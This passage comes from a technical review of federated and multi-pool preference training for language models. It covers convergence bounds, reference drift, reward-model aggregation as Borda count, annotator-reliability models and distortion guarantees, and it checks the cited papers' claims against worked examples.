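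The paper also claims a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. It states that, on some problems, any method that samples at most S sites and takes at most E local steps must leave an error of order Eκ²/S or ζ/√(SR). The Eκ²/S term does not shrink with more rounds, so disagreement would permanently limit accuracy. This conflicts with the upper bound, in which the effect of disagreement disappears as the step size falls. The lower bound also fails on the example offered as proof, where half the sites have their optimum at a and half at −a. If all of them take part, their movements cancel at x = 0, and FedAvg settles exactly at the pooled optimum for any number of local steps. The argument is only an outline, and it analyses FedAvg with a particular step size, so it cannot establish a limit for every algorithm. It does support the narrower conclusion that FedAvg with a fixed step size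 and few sites per round keeps an error that grows with disagreement.

### Tests with five small sites

The experiments used DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and five sites with 120 pairs each. Training lasted 80 rounds, normally with three local steps per round. The table shows the gradient remaining at the end of training, on a scale where a run that made no progress stayed near 1.

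| Setting | Stanford Human Preferences | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 local step | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 local steps | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 6 local steps | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1 site per round | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 3 sites per round | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 5 sites per round | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| No delay | 0.30 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Up to 2 rounds late | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Up to 5 rounds late | 0.72 | 1.0 |

More local steps per round helped, but they also meant more training, since a site taking six steps per round took 480 in total and a site taking one took 80. Six steps per round still gave the smallest final gradient on HH-RLHF at learning rates 100 and 1,000 times higher, so drift never outweighed the benefit of extra training in these experiments. The sites also held separate parts of one dataset, so they differed less than pools that label the same answers in opposite ways.

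Central training ranked last on both datasets. The paper attributes this to a smaller batch size, four pairs per step compared with 20 across the five federated sites combined. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether distributed training is better. The paper also reports only gradients, losses and differences between the sites' models, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers improved or whose preferences it learned.

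The last three rows test staleness, which arises when a site starts local training from an old copy of the model. According to the theory, a delay of up to q rounds adds a penalty proportional to η³E(κ² + ζ²)q. At the experiments' step size of 0.0001, η³ is 10⁻¹², so the penalty should have been negligible. But a delay of two rounds more than doubled the remaining gradient on one dataset and stopped progress on the other, HH-RLHF. The paper acknowledges that the stall was worse than its theory predicts. One possible reason is that the experiments used AdamW, which rescales every step, so their learning rate of 0.0001 isn't equivalent to η in the theorem. Whatever the cause, the bound is not a safe guide to how much delay a real system can tolerate.

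### Averaging with neighbours instead of a server

In the serverless version, each site averages its model with its neighbours' models and then takes a gradient step on its own pairs. The bound becomes

2D/(ηR) + 16L²η²(2ζ² + κ²)/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly differences between the sites die out as they mix. For five sites in a line, 1 − ρ² is 0.24. It is 0.71 for a ring and 1 if every site exchanges models with every other. The theory therefore expects about three times as much disagreement between models in a line as in a ring. In the experiments the line had roughly nine times as much on Stanford Human Preferences and between five and six times as much on HH-RLHF. A star, in which four sites communicate only through a fifth, should have done slightly better than the ring, but it did worst of all. The paper attributes this to the central site's unusual position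 in such a small network.

Removing the server also changes how much each site's feedback counts. The federated version weights sites by their number of pairs, while the serverless objective weights all sites equally. A clinic with 500 pairs then has as much influence as a contractor with 499,500. Some developers may want equal weighting, but they should choose it deliberately, not get it as a side effect of the network design.

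### Reference drift

Reference drift can pull sites towards different targets even when their annotators agree. Jiang and colleagues define it as the difference between the rewards that two sites' references imply:

β log(π(y)/πᵢ(y)) − β log(π(y)/πⱼ(y)) = β log(πⱼ(y)/πᵢ(y)),

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the references at sites i and j. The policy cancels out, so drift depends only on the references and is zero whenever they are the same.

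Suppose two pools both prefer answer 1 in 73% of their judgements, which is a log-odds of 1. With β at 0.1, each site trains until log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) is 1/0.1 = 10 higher than in its own reference model. If this log-ratio is 0 in one reference model and 2 in the other, the sites train the shared model toward different targets, 10 and 12, even though their pools agree completely.

Jiang and colleagues propose a *synchronised reference update*. Every few rounds, the server sends out the current shared policy, and all sites adopt it as their new reference. In a network without a server, each site instead adopts the average of its own and its neighbours' policies.

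A simpler remedy is to give every site the same reference at the start and never change it. With LoRA, this takes no extra storage if the adapter starts from zero, because the reference is the model with its adapter switched off. Reference drift is then a risk mainly for unusual systems, such as those that let each hospital fine-tune its own reference or let sites join with different versions of the model.

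Repeated resets also weaken the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, π₀. DPO's solution multiplies the reference's probabilities by e^(r/β), apart from the normalizing constant Z. If training converges between resets, each new phase multiplies them by that factor again. After k phases the policy is proportional to π₀e^(kr/β), the same result as a single phase with β/k.

Jiang and colleagues use an example to show that drift can halt training. Two sites have opposite preferences about one pair of answers. Each site's reference already slightly favours the answer its own pool prefers, and the shared policy starts out giving the two answers nearly equal probability. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so their average is close to zero and the policy stalls. They state that this would not happen if the sites shared a reference.

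The policy would stall even if both sites used a reference that, like the policy, is indifferent between the answers. In that case h is 0 at both sites, both gradients have a weight of 0.5, and they cancel exactly. If the references instead lean by a log-ratio of 1 in opposite directions and β is 0.1, both weights rise to 0.52 and the gradients still cancel. The policy stalls because the two pools prefer opposite answers, which makes indifference the optimum for their pooled labels, and no shared reference would satisfy both pools.

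The accompanying experiment is the small one in which distributed training did worse than central training, with 120 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences split among five sites. Its model may be smaller than the stated 16 million parameters, because the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues list add up to only about 4 million. The model had no pretrained weights, and training changed just 4,096 of its parameters. After 50 rounds the losses were:

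| Training method | Reference model | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Central, on pooled data | Not described | 0.42 |
| Serverless, no resets | Frozen at the start | 0.55 |
| Federated, with synchronised resets | Shared policy, updated every 4 rounds | 0.62 |
| Federated, no resets | Not synchronised | 0.68–0.70 |
| Serverless, with neighbour resets | Neighbourhood average, updated every 4 rounds | 0.68–0.70 |

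A policy that equals its reference has a loss of 0.69, so the last two methods appear to have learned almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues blame reference drift for the failure of federated training without resets, but they describe nothing that would have made the references differ. If all sites kept their starting model as the reference, as is normal in federated training, there was no drift to correct. The serverless run without resets did keep its references frozen, and it had no drift either if its sites began with identical weights. It did better than every other distributed method, so frozen references can't be what made the federated run fail.

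The references clearly diverged only in the serverless run with neighbour resets, which also stalled. That is consistent with drift doing harm, but the resets could also explain the stall. When a site adopts its current policy as the reference, its loss returns to 0.69 by definition, and adopting a neighbourhood average has nearly the same effect if the policies are close. Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether the plotted losses all refer to the original model. If they don't, the losses aren't comparable between methods. The other two measurements, the distance between sites' weights and the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly, don't isolate reference drift either. Central training ranked 67% of 60 held-out pairs correctly, with a standard error of about six percentage points.

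Jiang and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept, not as evidence that the method is ready for use. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of drift from the effect of resetting. A better test would give the sites different references, hold everything else fixed, and judge all the final policies against the same model.

### Reinforcement learning at each site

Instead of DPO, sites can run reinforcement learning on their own feedback. In the method of Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, each site adds its feedback to a task reward:

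reward = task reward + λ × human feedback.

Each site trains its copy of the policy on this combined reward for several steps, then uploads the change. The server averages the changes. Each site can have its own reward model, which it never shares.

Fan and colleagues prove a convergence bound under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which ensures that training cannot get stuck at a policy worse than the best one. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and another shrinks as the number of sites grows. A third part, proportional to λ times the largest possible feedback, shrinks with neither. The bound therefore counts human feedback as error, even though the feedback is part of the reward that training is meant to maximise. It is tightest when λ is zero, meaning that the sites ignore their annotators.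 The theorem limits how much feedback can harm convergence, but it does not show that the policy learns from the feedback.

A further theorem compares the shared policy with the sites' own policies. Let Pₖ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from site k's policy to the shared one. On the task reward, the shared policy does at least as well as the sites' own policies do on average, minus a penalty of

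C × (average of √Pₖ), with C = 2√2 × (largest total reward)/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount on future rewards. The more the sites' policies differ from the shared one, the less the theorem guarantees. The guarantee runs out quickly. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy's total return must lie between −10 and 10, and C is 283. The penalty reaches 20, the whole of that range, when Pₖ is only 0.005. That is roughly the difference between choosing an action 50% of the time and 55% of the time.

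Fan and colleagues also state that raising λ lowers shared performance in proportion to λ. Their proof gives only an upper limit on this drop, so the trade-off between personalisation and shared performance is plausible but unproven.

They tested the method on film ratings and text generation, both with simulated feedback. In the ratings test, ten users from the MovieLens dataset each acted as a site, and the model predicted whether a user would give a film at least four stars. A program reported whether predictions were too high, too low or about right, and which of two films the user preferred. Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. The paper describes this figure as a weighted average of the users' accuracies, yet gives individual users' final accuracies as 55.5% to 75.3%. An average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so at least one of these numbers is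 wrong or measures something else. Correlations between predicted and actual film rankings also varied widely between users, from 0.06 to 0.61.

For text generation, five sites trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10,000 film reviews each. A sentiment classifier scored the text in place of human annotators. Each site based between 10% and 90% of the reward on sentiment and the rest on fluency. In a single run, average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds and overtook central training after about 1,500 samples. The sites differed only in how much weight they gave sentiment. None rewarded text that another penalised, so the experiment did not test the hardest kind of disagreement.

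### Several objectives at each site

A single site may also train for conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Sending a separate gradient for each goal would multiply the traffic by the number of goals. In *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026), each site resolves the conflict locally and sends one updated adapter.

At every local step, the site computes a gradient gⱼ for each goal j. It then chooses weights wⱼ, which are at least zero and add up to 1, to minimise

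‖Σ wⱼgⱼ‖² + c Σ wⱼ².

The first part finds a combined direction that improves every goal at once, if one exists. Used alone, it can be very sensitive to noise. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0.1) and the harmlessness gradient is (1, −0.1), so each gets a weight of 0.5. If noise at one site lowers the first entry of the harmlessness gradient to 0.98, the weights become 0.01 for helpfulness and 0.99 for harmlessness. The same error in the helpfulness gradient at another site would reverse these weights. The two sites would then train toward different goals despite having the same data and aims.

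The second part of the formula pulls the weights back towards equality. With c at 0.05, and with the gradients rescaled as Nourzad and colleagues do in their experiments, the first site's weights become 0.42 and 0.58. In their convergence theorem, the error from such accidental disagreement is proportional to

ηE√(M³)/(c√B),

where M is the number of goals and B the batch size. Doubling c halves this error, but a large enough c amounts to weighting all goals equally and gives up on adapting to the gradients. The theorem covers a simpler algorithm than the one in the experiments. It also guarantees only a point where no small change would improve every goal, and a very helpful but harmful model could be such a point. To choose between the possible compromises, a developer can replace c with a separate penalty for each goal, and Nourzad and colleagues found that lowering a goal's penalty raised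 its final score.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, was trained at eight sites. It was more helpful than a model trained with one set of weights chosen by the server, and about as harmless. In a separate run with two sites and no penalty on the weights, the sites' weights fluctuated erratically, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scores were both lower.

The sites in these tests contributed prompts, and public reward models judged the responses. In one test, half the sites used a different reward model for helpfulness, and the training curves hardly changed. This suggests that the method can work when sites measure the same quality in different ways. It is weaker evidence about annotator pools with opposed values, because two reward models for helpfulness will probably give most answers similar scores.

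## Error or disagreement: what one reward model makes of conflicting labels

Labels from several pools can conflict because some annotators misread an answer or click at random, or because annotators who read both answers carefully want different things. A developer would like to discard the errors and keep the genuine disagreements, but counting votes can't separate them. Suppose 100 people judge one pair and 70 choose answer 1. Perhaps 70 people prefer answer 1 and 30 prefer answer 2. Or perhaps all 100 would prefer answer 1 if they read carefully, but 60 of them click at random, so answer 1 gets the 40 attentive votes and about 30 of the random ones.

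Asking annotators the same question twice helps distinguish disagreement from error, because a person with a real preference usually gives the same answer both times and a random clicker often doesn't. But an annotator who misread the instructions and always marks the worse answer is also consistent, so consistency doesn't prove that the labels reflect a real preference.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

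One way to deal with bad labels is to estimate each annotator's reliability along with the answers' scores. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did this with a model called Crowd-BT. Each annotator k has a number ηₖ between 0 and 1, and

P(k prefers i to j) = ηₖσ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(sⱼ − sᵢ),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two answers' scores. With η at 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With η at 0.5 the probability is 50% whatever the scores, so the annotator's labels have no effect on them, and random clickers drop out of the fit. With η at 0, the model treats every label as its opposite. Chen and colleagues describe annotators near 0 as malicious or poorly informed.

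That is reasonable when the question has a right answer, such as which of two texts is harder to read. It works badly when pools have different tastes. Suppose a large pool chooses answer 1 in 90% of its judgements and a smaller pool chooses it in 20%. If the model takes the large pool to be fully reliable, σ(s₁ − s₂) is 0.9. The smaller pool's η must then satisfy 0.9η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.2, which gives η = 0.125. More generally, if the model predicts a share P above one half for answer 1 and a pool chooses it with share q, then

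η − ½ = (q − ½)/(2P − 1).

Any pool that chooses the majority's answer less than half the time therefore gets an η below one half.

Its labels then work in reverse. Let d be s₁ − s₂. When this pool votes for answer 2, the log-likelihood of that vote changes with d at the rate

(1 − 2η)σ(d)(1 − σ(d))/P(vote for answer 2),

which is positive whenever η is below one half. Each vote for answer 2 therefore pushes answer 1's score up. If the smaller pool supplies 30% of the labels, ordinary pooled training predicts that 69% of judgements will favour answer 1. Crowd-BT predicts 90% for a reliable annotator, exactly as if the smaller pool shared the majority's opinion and had written it down wrongly.

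The labels alone can't show which pool is right, because reversing every score and replacing each η with 1 − η leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues choose between the two solutions by starting with η at 1 for everyone and fitting the scores first, which favours the larger side. When many annotators are likely to be bad, they suggest setting the starting values from questions with known answers, but contested questions of taste have no known answers.

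Few pools disagree with the others about everything, and a single η per pool hides partial disagreement. A pool that agrees with the others about coding and cooking but opposes them on politics will get a high η. The model then treats the pool's political labels as part of its ordinary error rate.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model that changes how mistakes arise but still has this problem. The probability that annotator k prefers answer i to answer j is σ(cₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the answers' scores and the annotator's competence cₖ is between −1 and 1. A careless annotator now errs mostly on close calls. When two scores differ by 0.5, an annotator with c = 0.5 picks the better answer 56% of the time, as does a Crowd-BT annotator with η = 0.75. When the scores differ by 4, the first is right 88% of the time and the second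 only 74%. The method needs no questions with known answers, and Shejole and colleagues report that it withstands large numbers of random clickers and hostile workers. But they call a worker with c = −1 "adversarial", and a sincere pool whose tastes are the reverse of the majority's would get the same value.

Keeping pools separate is a partial remedy. A hospital can estimate its clinicians' reliability by comparing them with one another before it trains a model. A careless clinician then loses influence, but the clinicians' shared disagreement with a contractor's workforce doesn't count against them. Clinicians who disagree with most of their colleagues can still lose influence, even if they are careful.

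### How much of the disagreement is error

The PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. It shows that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context, according to *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Its breadth is unusual, but it averages only 20 people per country, too few to train a separate reward model for each.

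*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two datasets previously released only with merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators favoured different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

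To find the causes of the disagreements, the researchers built a list of categories from 100 contested pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign several causes to a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
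| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotator error. Their evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes by reading the answers instead of asking the annotators. Almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so a reader can find a plausible reason for a disagreement even if a random click caused it.

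Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, form preferences on the spot, and understand the same question differently. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so collecting more of them would not cancel the errors. But if some groups find the questions harder than others, removing inconsistent annotators also changes whom the data represent.

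The two studies are compatible, since a dataset can contain both strong tastes and careless labels, but they give conflicting advice. *Diverging Preferences* favours keeping dissenting labels, while a filter for unreliable annotators would remove some of them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes the second approach on the same two datasets. It estimates each annotator's reliability and uses that to control how strongly their labels affect training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the method treats each position in the list of labels as one annotator. The paper acknowledges that this adds noise to the reliability estimates.

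A third possibility is that people like both answers but have to choose one. Chua and colleagues tested this by letting people accept as many answers as they wanted. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local life, with three answers and three participants per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers were each accepted by a majority. For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence can reasonably be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

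Lenient judging could explain the whole 79% figure, without any shared cultural outlook. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgement had independently had that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The result does show that forced choices can produce disagreement between people who would be content with either answer.

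### What merging the labels does

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winner, which makes opinion look more settled than it is. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer answer in some kind of pair. The longer answer wins the vote 65% of the time with three randomly chosen annotators, 68% with five, and 98% with 101. A bigger panel produces a more one-sided reward model, although opinion is still split 60–40. If a site takes a majority vote before training, no method of combining updates can recover the minority's share.

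Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every label gave the answer it scored higher a 67% chance of being preferred, on average. Training on merged labels raised this to 79%. On pairs that most annotators called ties, it rose from 58% to 66%.

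They also report that reward models score contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones. The results for a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's merged helpfulness scores support a milder version of this:

| Type of pair | Average gap between the two predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
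| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap was smaller for contested pairs, but at 1.34 it was still far from neutral, even though people felt strongly on both sides. A policy trained on these scores would therefore learn to satisfy one side.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how merging conflicting labels affects the trained language model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. They then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways, and measured changes relative to the same models without this training.

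| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous answers only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. A simpler explanation for the poor result with unanimous answers is that there were too few of them. Raters differed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, which would have left only about 260. Comparing averaging with using the first rater is more informative, because both leave one rating per answer. Averaging worked much better, but it would also work better if all the raters were trying to measure the same quality and making random errors. The experiment is good evidence for using all the ratings, but it doesn't show whether raters disagreed because of error or taste.

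The raters' demographics also mattered, though less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar, at 0.046. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so these differences reflect one model's standard, which matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

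People within each group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Splitting annotators into demographic pools would therefore leave most of the disagreement inside the pools.

### Why the scores follow total wins

Even if every label is sincere and the developer keeps all of them, a single reward model has to turn them into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that such a model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below them on each ballot.

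The result follows from the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose a prompt has several possible answers, people judge every pair equally often, and the model can give each answer any score. Let p(a, b) be the share of judgements that prefer a to b. For one pair, the slope is again the predicted share minus the actual one, σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b). Answer a's score affects every pair that includes a, so at the end of training these slopes must add up to zero:

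Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), summing over all rivals b.

The right-hand side is a's total win rate, and the left-hand side is the total the model predicts. Training therefore matches each answer's total but may get individual pairs wrong.

Suppose r(a) is higher than r(c). Adding a comparison of each answer with itself, worth σ(0) = ½, makes both sums run over the same list of answers. Every term in a's sum is then larger than the matching term in c's, because σ always increases. So a's total win rate is higher than c's, and the scores rank the answers by total win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a solution without affecting the order.

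In this example, two pools rank three answers. The first pool, with 55% of the people, ranks them A, B, C. The second, with 45%, ranks them B, C, A. Answer A gets 55% of the votes against each rival, for a total of 1.10. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.45. C gets 45% against A and none against B, for a total of 0.45. The reward model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. Solving the equations gives scores of 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

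| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each answer's total is right. Sites that exchange gradients at every step would arrive at the same scores.

B may well be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. But without C, which is nobody's favourite, the model would rank A first. Under instant-runoff voting, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses to choose between candidate answers, A would win outright with 55% of first choices, even with C on the list.

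No set of scores can accurately represent some preferences. Suppose three equal pools of annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit all three pairs, the model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by log 2 = 0.69, which would put A 2.08 above itself. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would if every annotator were indifferent between them.

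Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study whether describing the answers in more detail helps a reward model. They split the model's excess loss into the error from treating different answers as identical and the error from preference cycles that no score can fit. More detail reduces the first error but can increase the second by exposing more cycles. On three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at a medium level of detail. A model with no other restrictions could ignore extra detail, so the best possible fit shouldn't get worse, and the increases at high detail probably came from limited data or imperfect training. More detail about the answers also doesn't remove conflicts between the people judging them.

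### Which pairs each pool judges

The Borda result assumes that the same mix of people judges every pair. Separate sites often draw prompts and answers from their own work, so the mix may differ between pairs. For example, one of the two pools that rank the answers A, B, C and B, C, A might never see a particular pair, while the other judges it more often, so that the number of judgements per pair stays the same.

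| Who judges what | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pools judge every pair | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Second pool never compares A with B | 1.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| First pool never compares A with C | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

Answer A's rank changes from second to first to last, even though no annotator changes their mind. Weighting the pools differently can't fix this, because annotators never made the missing judgements.

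The number of judgements per pair also affects the ranking. If both pools judge every pair but compare A with B ten times as often as the other two pairs, A moves slightly ahead of B, because errors on that pair now carry more weight in the fit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The Arena compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

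HH-RLHF, the dataset used in several of the federated experiments, has a related problem. Annotators labelled half of its pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both halves has no input showing which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52.4% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

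Siththaranjan and colleagues address this with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Choosing answers by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A developer can tell from a wide range that labels conflict, but not why, because careless labels also widen it.

### How far the result can fall from average welfare

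Another way to judge a reward model is by how much people benefit from the answers it scores highly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant helps by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels mark the answer without it as better, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

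No method can always avoid this kind of mistake using comparisons alone, because a label records which answer someone prefers and not by how much. Random variation in people's choices gives some information about strength, since people are less consistent when the answers are close. Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this helps. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that a person prefers a to b with probability σ(t(u(a) − u(b))), where u is the answer's worth to them and t measures how reliably they choose what they value more. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a method delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

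(t/2) × (1 + e^(−t))/(1 − e^(−t)).

If people pick a worthless answer over an ideal one 1% of the time, t is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. Even with unlimited data, people may then get less than half the benefit they could have had.

The proof uses a population whose labels look like random clicks. Suppose 19% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The rest get nothing from A and 0.1 from each other answer. The small group almost always chooses A and the large group leans slightly against it, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another. A's average benefit is 0.19 and each other answer's is only 0.08, but with a long list of answers, a method could find A only by luck.

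RLHF can do worse than this limit. When the policy can move any distance from its reference model, its distortion at this t can't exceed 5.5. But Gölz and colleagues found cases where distortion grows exponentially with t when the policy must stay close to the reference. In these cases, people mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, and seldom with each other, so the scores of A and B depend on how each does against C. If the reference model hardly ever produces C, the policy has to choose between A and B using scores that are inaccurate for that comparison. DPO has the same weakness. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model, which is closer to normal practice.

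An alternative called Nash learning achieves the 2.34 limit. It looks for a policy whose answers would win or tie on average against those of any other permitted policy, so it doesn't need a single score per answer. Its guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so a particular group can still do badly.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method trains one policy that may answer differently depending on a user's groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured benefit with held-out ratings. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both are far below the worst case of 2.34, although choosing between four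 coffees is much simpler than choosing between chatbot answers. In theory, a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite and the policy is free to choose it. Low agreement within groups, like that among Ali and colleagues' raters, would weaken this benefit.

### Limits of the comparison with elections

Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that results about voting need adjustment before they apply to reward models. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and voting theory often assumes that every voter ranks all of them. In preference training, the possible answers are endless, each annotator sees only a few pairs, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the model. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has judged, whereas an election only has to produce a winner.

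Some requirements for voting rules still apply after this change. Dai and Fleisig rewrite unanimity, for example, to mean that if everyone in the population would prefer one answer by some margin, the reward model should score that answer higher, even if neither answer was in the training data. Other requirements no longer apply, such as the rule that a candidate whom most voters rank first must win. They also consider strategic voting less pressing when there are very many answers.

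Their objection applies to the Borda result, which assumes that the model can score every answer independently and that people compare every pair. Many preference datasets contain only two answers per prompt, in which case Borda picks the one that more people prefer, and the example with A, B and C can't arise.

A real reward model, however, applies what it learns from one prompt to others. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of features such as length, politeness and use of lists. When the loss is at its minimum, the average amount of each feature in the answers the model predicts people will choose equals the average amount in the answers they did choose. The model no longer has to match any single answer's win rate, but it still merges the pools' preferences. If one pool prefers long answers and another prefers short ones, their labels push the weight on length in opposite directions,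 even if the two pools never judge the same prompt.

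## Training shared judges and letting them vote

A reward model scores each answer separately, but an annotator chooses between two answers. Sites can together train a shared model, which Wu and colleagues call a *binary selector*, to make that choice directly. The server then uses it to label new pairs for DPO. The basic version, FedBis, has one selector, and the extended version, FedBiscuit, has several that vote on each pair. In both, only the server trains the language model that users will talk to.

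### One judge for two answers

The selector is a language model that reads a prompt followed by answers A and B, and can output only "A" or "B". Training minimizes the negative log-probability of the annotator's choice. The input also includes an instruction, which for summaries is to choose the more precise and concise one, so the selector starts with a standard of quality that did not come from the annotators.

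Wu and colleagues chose a selector over a reward model because it takes fewer resources to train. A reward model's Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scores of both answers, so a device has to keep the intermediate results of two passes through the network, each including the prompt, until it has computed the gradient. A selector reads the prompt and both answers in a single pass. For a 400-token post and two 50-token summaries, a reward model holds intermediate results for 900 tokens and a selector for 500. With a 50-token prompt and two 300-token answers, the figures are 700 and 650, so the saving nearly disappears.

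Each pair appears in the training data twice, once in each order. Otherwise, if the preferred answer came first in 60% of pairs, a selector could be right 60% of the time by always choosing the first answer. With both orders, that strategy is right exactly half the time. But the selector now needs two passes per pair, so in the first example it reads 1,000 tokens, compared with the reward model's 900. By this rough count, the design saves memory but not total computation, though memory may still be the tighter limit on a phone.

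A selector can also represent preferences that no reward model can fit, because it doesn't give each answer a score. For example, it can learn all three majorities in the earlier preference cycle, where most annotators preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Labelling the server's own pairs

Once the sites have trained the selector with FedAvg, the rest of the work happens on the server:

1. The server takes prompts of its own and has the language model write several answers to each.
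2. It forms every possible pair of answers to a prompt, so four answers give six pairs.
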